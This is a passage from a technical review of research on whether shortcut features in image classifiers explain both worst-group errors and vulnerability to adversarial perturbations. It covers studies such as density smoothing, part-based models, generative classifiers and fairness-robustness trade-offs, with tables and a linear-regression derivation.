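Accuracy on each group depends on the following values, where m is a feature's squared average divided by its variance:

- Majority: (m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)
- Minority: (m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)

A value of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy, 1 to about 84% and 2 to about 98%. Neither formula depends on scale, so if a shortcut's average and standard deviation both become 30 times smaller, m₂ and the accuracy on both groups stay the same.

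For example, suppose the core feature has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the shortcut matches the label for 95% of examples. The formulas give these results for a large shortcut and one 30 times fainter:

| Shortcut | Its weight | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy, attacked within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 3, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.59 | 98% | 28% | 95% |
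| Average 0.1, standard deviation 0.05 | 17.8 | 98% | 28% | Almost 0% |

A test of group accuracy could not tell these two classifiers apart, although one is very easy to attack and the other is not.

### Equal accuracy, unequal protection

A shortcut can also make one group easier to attack without causing any errors on ordinary inputs. In the noise-free example, let s be 0.5 and both weights be 1. The classifier labels every example correctly, but majority examples are 1.06 from the boundary and minority examples only 0.35. An attacker who can move each input by a distance of up to 0.5 can therefore cause errors on every minority example but on no majority examples.

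*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) calls such differences "robustness bias" and measures them by the share of each group that lies further than a chosen distance from the boundary. In one of its datasets, three classes had similar accuracy, but one lay closer to the boundary than the others. This connects the two failures without requiring a very faint shortcut. But groups can lie at different distances for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so finding a difference doesn't identify its cause.

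### Do networks prefer large shortcuts or faint ones?

How often shortcuts cause both failures depends partly on which shortcuts networks learn. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a task much like the worked example. Each input had a core value equal to the label, a shortcut value of 10 or −10, and 298 values of random noise. The shortcut's sign matched the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples.

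A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training data and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, standard training moves it towards the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1. Small weights mean a large distance to the boundary, the same distance that protects against attacks. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved that the resulting model depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough and exceptions are rare enough.

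In this case, a preference for keeping training examples far from the decision boundary produces the biased errors. This poses a problem for the fourth premise, because the same preference would normally make a classifier harder to attack.

Puli and colleagues propose training models to give every example a similar margin, because a shortcut raises the margin for the majority and lowers it for the exceptions. In the worked example, this would rule out both shortcuts but not the faint feature that holds for everyone, which gives both groups a margin of 3. The classifier could therefore lose its bias and still be fragile. Controlling the margin also may not remove every shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that linear networks can still favour shortcuts under a loss that keeps margins from growing, and concluded that the preference for large margins is not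 the only cause.

Simplicity can push networks the other way, towards features that leave examples close to the boundary. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. They proved that a one-hidden-layer network can rely almost entirely on a feature that needs one piece and ignore an equally predictive feature that needs more. This holds even when the simpler feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance.

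They also tested the idea on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four network designs learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the digits between pictures left the networks unable to separate the classes, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. One of the designs classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

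The researchers then looked for one small pattern that would fool a network when added to any picture. For a DenseNet-121, another common design, 99.3% of the pattern's allowed change fell on the digit. The same feature therefore explained both why the network failed when the digit was misleading and why it was vulnerable to attack.

Shah and colleagues attribute the weakness to the features that the network ignores. If a classifier gives equal weight to 50 equally strong features, an attacker has to alter many of them, and the distance to the boundary is about 7 times (√50) greater than if it used only one. They argue that a network using both halves of the picture would be harder to fool. Their argument does not show that a network using only the vehicle would also be harder to fool, and cars and trucks contain plenty of fine detail for an attacker to alter.

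This is the clearest example of a single feature causing both failures, but the researchers built the dataset to contain one very simple feature that always predicted the correct label. They hypothesize that real spurious features are also simple. Backgrounds and gender may be simple in this sense, but nobody has counted the pieces of boundary they require.

### A shortcut that makes attacks harder

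Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested a real network with a large shortcut. They made most pictures from the first five of CIFAR-10's ten classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave a minority the opposite tint. The tint added 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

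The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority pictures from 1:1, where the tint is unrelated to the class, to 19:1, where it matches the class 95% of the time. They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on each version and attacked each model on test pictures with the same mix of tints as its training set.

A stronger correlation raised accuracy on ordinary pictures, as expected when a useful clue becomes more reliable. It raised accuracy under attack even more, and the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on ordinary pictures. If relying on spurious features always made networks easier to attack, accuracy under attack should have fallen.

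The size of the tint helps explain this result. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so turning a red tint into a green one takes an ℓ2 change of about 11.3, and going halfway takes about 5.7. The MIT experiments on non-robust features limited the change to 0.5. An attacker under that limit can hardly change the tint and has to alter other features of the picture.

The choice of classes may have increased the benefit. CIFAR-10's standard order puts cats and dogs in different halves, as well as cars and trucks, so the tint helped the classifier tell apart classes that are otherwise easy to confuse.

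Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived and conclude that some spurious correlations may cause vulnerability while "others do the opposite". The result also depends on test pictures that keep the correlation. If most of them had the opposite tint, a network that relied on the tint would probably do badly even without an attack. The experiment shows that a shortcut can protect against small changes, but not that it makes a classifier more reliable overall.

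Two further experiments support the result without using tinting. In the first, the researchers made pictures brighter or darker and got the same pattern. In the second, they used Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds. They adapted some networks to pictures whose new background came from the same class and others to pictures with random backgrounds, then tested each network on the kind of picture it had been adapted to. Same-class backgrounds raised accuracy with and without an attack, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack. However, these networks had already been through adversarial training, so they may have learned to recognise backgrounds from cues that are hard to alter.

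This effect may also occur without planted shortcuts. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for small sets of image frequencies, mostly corresponding to textures, that were enough for a network to recognise a class. The network with the most of these shortcuts was also the most resistant to attack. This is weak evidence, because the networks had different designs and the researchers used only a single-step attack.

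### Background cues in adversarial perturbations

A tint covers the whole picture evenly, so a network can recognise it from a large, simple cue. Other visible shortcuts may reach the network through fainter cues. People notice gender easily, for example, but *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox* (2020) describes using small adversarial changes to make a network assign a face to the other gender. A shortcut that is obvious to people can therefore be fragile in the network. The paper uses these changes to create more training examples of rare combinations, such as men with arched eyebrows. It warns that a change might also alter the network's prediction about the eyebrows, which is the main task, so its method adds a requirement to prevent this.

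*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that attacks and biased errors can share features. The paper uses Waterbirds to repeat the random-label version of the MIT relabelling experiment. The new networks, all ResNet-50s, again learned from pictures whose labels matched only the perturbations.

The researchers compared ordinary adversarial perturbations with *plausible counterfactuals*, which are changes designed to alter the network's answer while keeping the picture similar to real pictures of the new class. The method looks for the altered picture that minimises:

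squared size of the change + γ × loss for the new label − τ × plausibility + β × number of values changed

The constants γ, τ and β set the weight of each term. (This τ is unrelated to the one in the group-accuracy formulas.) The study also included simpler counterfactuals that are only required to keep the change small.

| Training pictures (Waterbirds) | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
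|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial perturbations, ℓ2 | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial perturbations, ℓ∞ | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Simple counterfactuals | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations had nearly the same average accuracy as the network trained on the original pictures, but their worst-group accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower. On SpuCoAnimals, a set of photographs in which big dogs are usually outdoors and small dogs indoors, worst-group accuracy was also lower, at 56.1% and 57.5% with the two kinds of adversarial perturbation, compared with 65.6% for the original pictures.

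Random labels break the original link between backgrounds and labels, so the new networks probably learned it from the perturbations rather than from the unaltered content. The attacked network used water as evidence for waterbirds, so a change that pushed it towards "waterbird" would include faint signs of water, which the new network would then learn to use. Heat maps of which parts of a picture influenced each network fit this account. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations relied mainly on the background, while the one trained on plausible counterfactuals relied mainly on the animal. However, the published comparison shows only one bird and one dog.

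A network can also have low worst-group accuracy because the scenery is unfamiliar. This probably explains the 75.2% scored by the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on grey backgrounds. The figures for adversarial perturbations are well below that, which suggests that unfamiliar scenery isn't the only cause, but the two studies trained their networks differently.

The plausible counterfactuals complicate the idea of a shared cause. They also came from a network trained on the original, biased pictures, yet training on them gave worst-group accuracy 11 points higher than ordinary training did. A counterfactual can therefore change a biased network's answer without passing on much of that network's reliance on backgrounds. The plausible counterfactuals look more like real pictures than the simple ones and also change fewer values, so it is unclear from this comparison which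 property matters.

Sadiku and colleagues measured what new networks learned from the perturbations, but not how much of each attack's success came from background cues. These comparisons also didn't test whether the networks with less background bias were harder to attack. The results are good evidence that some features are involved in both failures on Waterbirds, but they don't show how large that overlap is.

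Their findings may also be compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues. An ordinary network can recognise water partly from faint ripples in brightness, which an attacker can imitate, while an adversarially trained network has to rely on broader patches of colour and shape. The same lake could then be a shortcut that is fragile in the first network but robust in the second. Neither study tested this directly, but it would explain why backgrounds appear in adversarial perturbations in one study and improve accuracy under attack in the other.

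## What happens when shortcuts or group gaps are reduced

If the fourth premise is true, a classifier that relies less on shortcuts will be harder to attack and will make fewer errors on its worst group. To test this, researchers have to reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut and check whether both problems decrease. Finding background cues in attacks on Waterbirds does not establish that they would.

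### What a decisive experiment needs

An experiment that reduces a network's reliance on a known shortcut should change as little else as possible. For example, researchers could train one network on the standard Waterbirds pictures and another on the same birds with random backgrounds, then measure worst-group accuracy and accuracy under attack on both. If they measured the two outcomes on different networks or datasets, the improvements could come from different features.

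The attack also has to be strong. Some training methods distort the gradients that many attacks follow but leave the decision boundary where it was. A weak attack then fails even though a small change to the image could still cause a wrong answer. AutoAttack is a common safeguard because it combines several kinds of attack.

The test set used for the attack should contain equal numbers of pictures from every group. Otherwise a shortcut that still holds in those pictures can raise accuracy under attack, as the red and green tints did in Moayeri and colleagues' work. The networks being compared should also have similar accuracy without an attack, because a picture that a network already gets wrong also counts as an error under attack.

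The studies that come closest each leave out at least one of these conditions.

### A penalty on inconsistent features

Yang and colleagues developed a training penalty, *density smoothing*, to reduce a network's reliance on non-robust features. They call a feature non-robust if its contribution to the network's output fluctuates when the picture changes slightly, whereas the MIT definition depends on an attacker.

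Training minimises:

ordinary loss + λ × ‖∇ₓ log Σ exp(fᵢ(x))‖

Here fᵢ(x) is the network's score for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for a list of slopes, each giving the effect of a small change to one brightness value. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula comes from treating exp(fᵢ(x)) as a measure of how plausible picture x and class i are together. Summing this measure over all classes gives the plausibility of the picture itself, called its marginal density. The penalty is large when tiny changes to the picture alter this density sharply. Yang and colleagues argue that features with fluctuating contributions cause such sharp changes, so training with this penalty should steer the network towards steadier features.

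This argument has a gap, because a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a network has dropped any feature. Subtracting the same amount from every class score doesn't change a classifier's answer or its class probabilities. If a network subtracted log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)) from all its scores, the penalty would be exactly zero for every picture, but the network would be as biased and as easy to attack as before. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

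It is also unclear why the penalty would affect large shortcuts, since a lake that fills half a photograph can change the scores a lot even when each pixel has only a slight effect.

### Irrelevant pixels and attacks

The researchers first tested the penalty on BlockMNIST. Each picture has a handwritten digit in one half and a fixed, uninformative pattern, the null block, in the other. The null block appears at the top or bottom at random.

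*Feature leakage* is the null block's influence on the network. It was measured by gradually fading the block in from black, adding up each pixel's effect on the output, and combining the effects into one number, which would ideally be zero.

For comparison, they trained a network with an older *input-gradient penalty*, which limits the slopes of a single class's score. They argue that under this penalty a feature can still affect the scores of other classes erratically. The table gives results for a small network with two hidden layers.

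| Training | Leakage | No attack | Attacked, ℓ2 | Attacked, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Density smoothing | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| Adversarial training | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

Density smoothing reduced leakage by more than a third and raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from zero to 29.36%, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary images from about 1% to 7%. Adversarial training gave similar leakage and ℓ∞ accuracy with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues still recommend it as a defense against attacks when there is enough computing power.

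The density-smoothing row seems to support a common cause, but the input-gradient row suggests otherwise. The input-gradient penalty produced most of the gain under the ℓ∞ attack, while leakage fell by only about 5%. The contrast was greater in larger networks. On a ResNet-18, the penalty raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 39.46% to 89.69%, while leakage fell only from 4.113 to 3.969. On VGG11, accuracy under attack improved from 79.54% to 84.72% even though leakage rose from 3.418 to 3.792.

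Density smoothing also involved a trade-off between reducing leakage and improving accuracy under attack. The researchers varied the norm used to measure the slopes, including norms between and beyond ℓ1 and ℓ2. Norms that favour a few large slopes over many small ones reduced leakage most, while those that mainly penalise the largest slopes gave the best accuracy under attack. If leakage and vulnerability had a single cause, the same norm should have been best for both.

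Leakage is also a poor substitute for reliance on a shortcut. Unlike a shortcut, the null block doesn't predict the label, so a network gains nothing by using it.

The attack on BlockMNIST was fairly weak. Its budget was 0.3, but it took only 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its starting point. Yang and colleagues ran better tests on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a density-smoothing penalty was 25.30% accurate under projected gradient descent and 24.42% under AutoAttack. The small difference suggests that the penalty does more than defeat weak attacks. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under attacks within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 4.92% to 15.19%, while accuracy without an attack stayed at 58.62%.

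### Group accuracy after smoothing

The researchers tested for biased errors on CelebA hair colour and Waterbirds, using ResNet-34s.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.90% | 94.90% | 62.90% | 87.70% |
| Group DRO | 59.44% | 94.96% | 63.60% | 87.60% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.66% | 92.12% | 58.18% | 85.50% |
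| Density smoothing | 85.62% | 92.30% | 63.78% | 86.48% |
| Density smoothing with Group DRO | 82.98% | 93.62% | 73.82% | 90.52% |

On CelebA, density smoothing raised worst-group accuracy by almost 36 points, far more than the several points by which results varied between runs. On Waterbirds, the gain was less than one point, well within the variation between runs. Density smoothing helped there only when combined with Group DRO.

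The CelebA gain may have little to do with the theory behind density smoothing, since the input-gradient penalty did nearly as well. Perhaps both penalties help by limiting how sharply the network responds to fine detail. A network may recognise gender partly from small details of the face, whereas a land or water background provides large patches of colour. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

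The comparison with Group DRO is misleading, because Group DRO reached 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds in results from Kirichenko and colleagues. Yang and colleagues do not mention the penalty on large parameters or the early stopping that Sagawa and colleagues used with Group DRO, which probably explains much of the difference. Density smoothing improved greatly on ordinary training on CelebA, but there is little reason to think it beats a well-tuned Group DRO.

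Two details of the training also make the penalty's effect harder to isolate. Yang and colleagues trained the networks with penalties at a different learning rate from the ordinary network. They also balanced the groups within each batch of training pictures, so the penalty may have depended on group labels to work.

The method reduced both adversarial vulnerability and bias, but in different networks on different datasets. The CelebA and Waterbirds networks were never attacked, and BlockMNIST has no groups defined by a shortcut. The networks that became less biased on CelebA could therefore be as easy to attack as before.

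### Removing the background

Removing the background is a more direct way to stop a classifier from using it. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, trained three ResNet-18s on photographs of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and sheep. Without an attack, the network trained on whole photographs had an accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 78% for the one trained on photographs cropped to the object and 80.3% for the one trained on objects cut out against a dark background.

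The network trained on cut-out objects was also the hardest to fool. Preventing the attacker from changing the dark area around the object made the network even more robust. A background can therefore help an attacker both because the network may have learned to use it and because it gives the attacker more pixels to alter. In these photographs, the object filled only about a fifth of the picture.

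Borji's results modestly support the idea that removing background shortcuts improves robustness. The networks differed in accuracy on unattacked images, so some of the gain under attack may reflect better recognition. Borji used only a single-step attack and five-step projected gradient descent, and did not measure differences between groups.

### Recognising an object by its parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built classifiers that have to find an object's parts before naming it. A first network labels each pixel as background or as a part, such as a head, foot or wheel. A much smaller network then names the object from this map alone. In one version, it receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, two for position and two for spread.

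Training combines two losses, where c sets the balance between them:

(1 − c) × classification loss + c × part-labelling loss

The researchers trained these models and ordinary ResNet-50s with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described earlier, and attacked them with AutoAttack. Each brightness value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | AutoAttack |
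|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet (mostly animals) | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| | Part-based | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes (people and vehicles) | ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 52.5% |
| | Part-based | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part (five common classes) | ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 12.6% |
| | Part-based | 88.5% | 29.5% |

The first two comparisons are especially useful because ordinary accuracy is almost the same. The researchers also designed attacks against the part-labelling stage, and none did better than AutoAttack. Successful attacks usually changed which animal the parts seemed to belong to but left the parts' shapes and the object's outline largely intact.

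Part-based models also relied less on misleading cues. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.1% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes, and from 40.6% to 45.7% on pictures with altered textures. The remaining errors are unsurprising, because the first network still sees the background and can use it to guess which animal a leg belongs to.

These results are the best evidence here that one change can reduce both problems, but they come from separate sets of networks. Sitawarin and colleagues used adversarial training for the networks they attacked and conventional training for those they tested on backgrounds and textures. Adversarial training can itself change how a network uses backgrounds, so the results from the conventionally trained networks may not apply to the attacked ones.

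It is also unclear which part of the method was responsible for the results. With standard adversarial training, one part-based model reached 78.1% ordinary accuracy without part labels and 86.5% with them. Its accuracy under attack was 39.9% without the labels and 39.2% with them. The labels mainly improved ordinary accuracy in this case, but the researchers chose this setting because its accuracy under attack was close to that of the ResNet-50.

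Part labels take a lot of work to make, but Sitawarin and colleagues got nearly the same results on Part-ImageNet when people labelled only a tenth of the pictures and another network labelled the rest. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset. Fifty people spent about 8,000 hours marking the parts in 100 pictures per class, and a network labelled the rest. Combined with adversarial training, part labels improved accuracy under attack and on several datasets that differ from ImageNet. This makes it less likely that the earlier gains depended on small datasets with convenient classes.

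### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is given a picture, while a *generative classifier* learns how probable a picture is given each label. To classify a picture, it picks the label that makes the picture most probable, after allowing for how common each label is.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) builds its classifiers from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To classify a picture, the method adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible label. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error.

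An ordinary classifier can nearly stop learning from pictures of waterbirds on water once it has learned to detect water. A generative classifier still has to learn about the bird because it models the whole picture. Measurements on a text dataset fit this explanation, since the training signal from examples that matched the shortcut quickly faded in an ordinary classifier but stayed roughly steady in a generative one.

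The researchers trained all the networks from scratch and used no group labels, so the ordinary networks are less accurate than those in many other studies.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 88.8% | 50.5% | 92.4% |
| Balanced classes | 31.6% | 90.8% | 68.9% | 94.1% |
| Generative | 79.4% | 96.8% | 69.4% | 91.2% |

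The gain on Waterbirds was very large, but on CelebA the generative classifier was only half a point better than an ordinary network trained on equal numbers of images from each class. The diffusion model had about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did not do better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

Generative classifiers can still use shortcuts. The researchers compared generative and ordinary linear classifiers on artificial data that contained a core feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many noisy values. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while the ordinary classifier needed thousands. When the core feature varied four times as much, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one, both on average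 and on the group where the shortcut was misleading.

The researchers conclude that generative classifiers give more weight to features that are consistent within a class. This may reduce bias without protecting against attacks. Their linear classifier weights independent features by the same rule as the best classifier in the earlier example of two animal species. That classifier relied heavily on a faint but reliable measurement. A generative classifier could therefore ignore an unreliable background and still depend on a pattern that an attacker can easily reverse.

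Li, Kumar and Pathak cite other work in which generative classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, and evidence that robustness to attacks does not carry over to other changes in the pictures. They do not test their own Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers under attack in their main experiments. Such a test would be slow because classifying even one picture takes many passes through the network.

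### Watermarks on chest X-rays

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) added symbols to X-rays as an exaggerated version of hospital marks, a realistic shortcut. Each of five chest conditions had its own symbol. In training, 81% of the X-rays carried the symbols for the conditions the patient had, 9% carried the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% carried no symbols.

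Researchers trained one ResNet-50 to predict diagnoses from X-rays and another, CLIP-style, to match X-rays with radiologists' written reports. They hoped that the network trained on reports would ignore marks, such as symbols, that the reports do not mention. They then trained both networks further on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking them the wrong way round gives 0.

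| Training | No symbols | Symbols on patients with the condition | Symbols on patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Diagnoses, then clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, then clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Training on reports did not prevent the shortcut. An AUC of 0.165 means that the network still followed the symbols most of the time when they were misleading. The symbols help to match an X-ray to its report because they indicate the conditions that the report describes. The main advantage of training on reports appeared after further training on clean X-rays, which largely corrected the network trained on reports but had almost no effect on the one trained on diagnoses.

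The X-rays that Palepu and Beam call "adversarial" mislead the network with plainly visible symbols, and the researchers did not search for the smallest change that would fool it. Their results show how to weaken a shortcut but do not measure robustness within an attack budget.

### Which outcomes researchers measured

Some researchers use attacks to reduce bias. In *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) first train a network to recognise gender while preventing it from learning hair colour. They then attack this network to find the patches it relies on, such as lipstick or eye shadow. A second network learns hair colour from the original pictures and versions with those patches altered. This reduced differences between men and women without lowering overall accuracy. The method depends on attacks disrupting gender cues, but the study's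 stated measures are accuracy and fairness, so it does not establish whether the second network is harder to attack.

| Change | Test of shortcuts or groups | Test under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Density smoothing | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds | Several attacks, on other datasets |
| Removing the background | None | Weak attacks |
| Part-based models | Misleading backgrounds and textures | AutoAttack, on separately trained networks |
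| Generative classifiers | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds | None in the main experiments |
| Training on X-ray reports | Misleading symbols | None |
| Altering gender cues | Differences between men and women | None among the stated measures |

None of these studies removes a shortcut from networks and then measures both group differences and adversarial vulnerability in those same networks, which is the comparison the fourth premise needs. One study measures both in the same networks, but it reduces the group differences directly instead of removing a shortcut.

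### When equal error rates make attacks easier

In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that making error rates more equal can make a classifier easier to attack. Their mathematical argument uses a classifier that separates two equally common classes by comparing a single measurement with a threshold. In one class, the measurement has a mean of μ₋ and a standard deviation of 1. In the other, it has a higher mean, μ₊, and a larger standard deviation, K.

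The two classes have equal error rates when the threshold is:

μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋)/(K + 1)

For example, suppose the averages are 0 and 6, K is 3, and an attacker can change the measurement by up to 0.5. The table compares this threshold with the best thresholds for two other goals, using the paper's formulas.

| Goal | Threshold | Error, narrow class | Error, wide class | Average error | Average error under attack |
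|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Lowest average error | 1.99 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Lowest error under attack | 2.32 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |

Equal error rates require a threshold closer to the narrow class, where examples are densely packed, so an attacker can push many of them across it. The best defence is to move the threshold towards the wide class, where examples are sparser.

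Tran and colleagues also proved that, of all thresholds between the two averages, the one with equal error rates has the smallest average distance to the examples. This is because when the classes are equally common and their error rates match, half of all examples lie on each side of the threshold. The threshold is therefore the median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to a set of numbers.

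The proof assumes limits on K and on the attack budget. It also assumes that the class with more varied examples has the higher error rate before any intervention. This follows from the set-up but may not be true of real groups.

### The same effect in image classifiers

The researchers then trained neural networks on three image datasets: UTKFace (faces), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They treated the classes as the groups. For UTKFace, these were five ethnic categories or nine age ranges. They used these tasks only as a demonstration and noted that predicting these traits from a face is flawed and raises ethical concerns.

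To reduce the differences, they minimised:

overall loss + λ × Σ |group's loss − overall loss|

As λ increased, the differences in accuracy shrank, but overall error generally rose and images moved closer to the decision boundary. The researchers estimated this distance from the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities. This gap measures confidence, so the attack results are better evidence.

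*Boundary error* is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer. It was up to 9% larger in networks trained for equal accuracy than in ordinary networks. This measure excludes pictures that the network already got wrong, so the increase does not just reflect the rise in ordinary error.

The effect appeared in several network designs and with a second fairness method, which gives extra weight to groups with high losses. It also appeared with a single-step attack that starts from a random point and with projected gradient descent. Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. A weak attack can underestimate but not overestimate how many answers an attacker could change. It would produce a false difference only if it worked less well against the ordinary networks.

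Adversarial training still helped when the researchers combined it with the fairness penalty. Larger training perturbations reduced errors under attack at every level of fairness they tried, but they also increased errors on ordinary pictures.

### A bounded loss as a remedy

Tran and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual loss functions. Under these, the loss keeps growing as an answer gets more wrong, so a few badly misclassified images can dominate a group's average. To bring that average down to the level of the other groups, training may move the decision boundary far into a region dense with examples.

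They propose the *ramp loss*, which never exceeds 1. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a score f(x), it is:

min(1, max(0, 1 − y × f(x)))

If the label is 1 and the score is −10, the ramp loss is 1, while the widely used logarithmic loss is about 10. The ramp loss is also 1 for a score of −2, so extreme errors have no more influence on the boundary than moderate ones.

In most of the comparisons, networks trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than networks trained with the standard loss. The ramp loss reduces the conflict between fairness and robustness but does not remove it. In the threshold example, equal error rates require a threshold of 1.50 and the best defence requires 2.32, whichever loss is used.

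The ramp loss could make it harder for a network to learn from exceptions to a shortcut, such as pictures of blond men. A network learns about hair colour from such pictures partly because it gets them badly wrong, which produces a large loss. The ramp loss is flat for bad errors, so these pictures would provide no training signal until the network was closer to getting them right. Tran and colleagues did not test groups of this kind.

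### Equal error rates are not the same as removing a shortcut

The threshold example has only one feature, a core feature. All three classifiers in the table use it and differ only in their thresholds. Changing the threshold makes the error rates equal, but it doesn't remove a shortcut because there was none. The result therefore counts against the idea that fairer classifiers are always more robust, but it does not show that removing shortcuts makes classifiers easier to attack.

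The groups Tran and colleagues compared were whole classes, and differences between classes provide little evidence about shortcuts. Forcing a classifier to be equally accurate on two classes does not address any particular shortcut.

A shortcut can also remain when error rates are equal. The Group DRO network that Deng and colleagues trained still encoded gender, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Removing a shortcut does not guarantee equal error rates either. In the threshold example, the most accurate classifier uses no shortcut but makes four times as many errors on one class as on the other.

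Even when training does remove a shortcut, the effect on vulnerability to attacks should depend on the shortcut's scale. In the earlier two-feature example, removing a faint shortcut would move the majority further from the boundary, and removing a large one would move it closer. Researchers could test this by adding strong tints to one copy of a dataset and faint tints to another. They would train networks with and without the link between tint and class, and measure each network's group accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

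## What adversarial training does to shortcuts and bias

If attacks succeed by altering shortcuts, a network trained to withstand attacks should rely less on shortcuts and make fewer biased errors. This prediction is easier to test than the effect of removing a shortcut, because many adversarially trained networks are publicly available. Most results contradict it. Adversarially trained networks usually depend more on backgrounds than ordinary networks do, and their accuracy varies more between classes.

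### The adversarial loss in a linear model

Moayeri and colleagues show how this can happen in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The true relationship is:

Y = θ* · X + W

- X is the list of features, some core and some spurious. The features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and their covariance matrix Σ describes how they vary together.
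- θ* is the list of true weights, which are zero for every spurious feature.
- W is random noise with variance σ_w².
- θ is the list of weights the model learns, so its prediction is θ · X.
- δ is the attacker's change to the features, whose size in the ℓp norm is at most ε.

Adversarial training minimises the average squared error after the worst permitted change. The most an attacker can shift the prediction is ε × ‖θ‖q, where ‖θ‖q is the size of the weights in the *dual norm*, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so an error of size |e| becomes:

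|e| + ε‖θ‖q

Squaring this and averaging over the data gives:

average of e² + 2ε‖θ‖q × average of |e| + ε²‖θ‖q²

The error e = Y − θ · X is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance:

σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w²

The average of e² is therefore σ², and the average of |e| is c₁σ, where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Writing c₂ for 1 − c₁², or about 0.36, the adversarial loss becomes:

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

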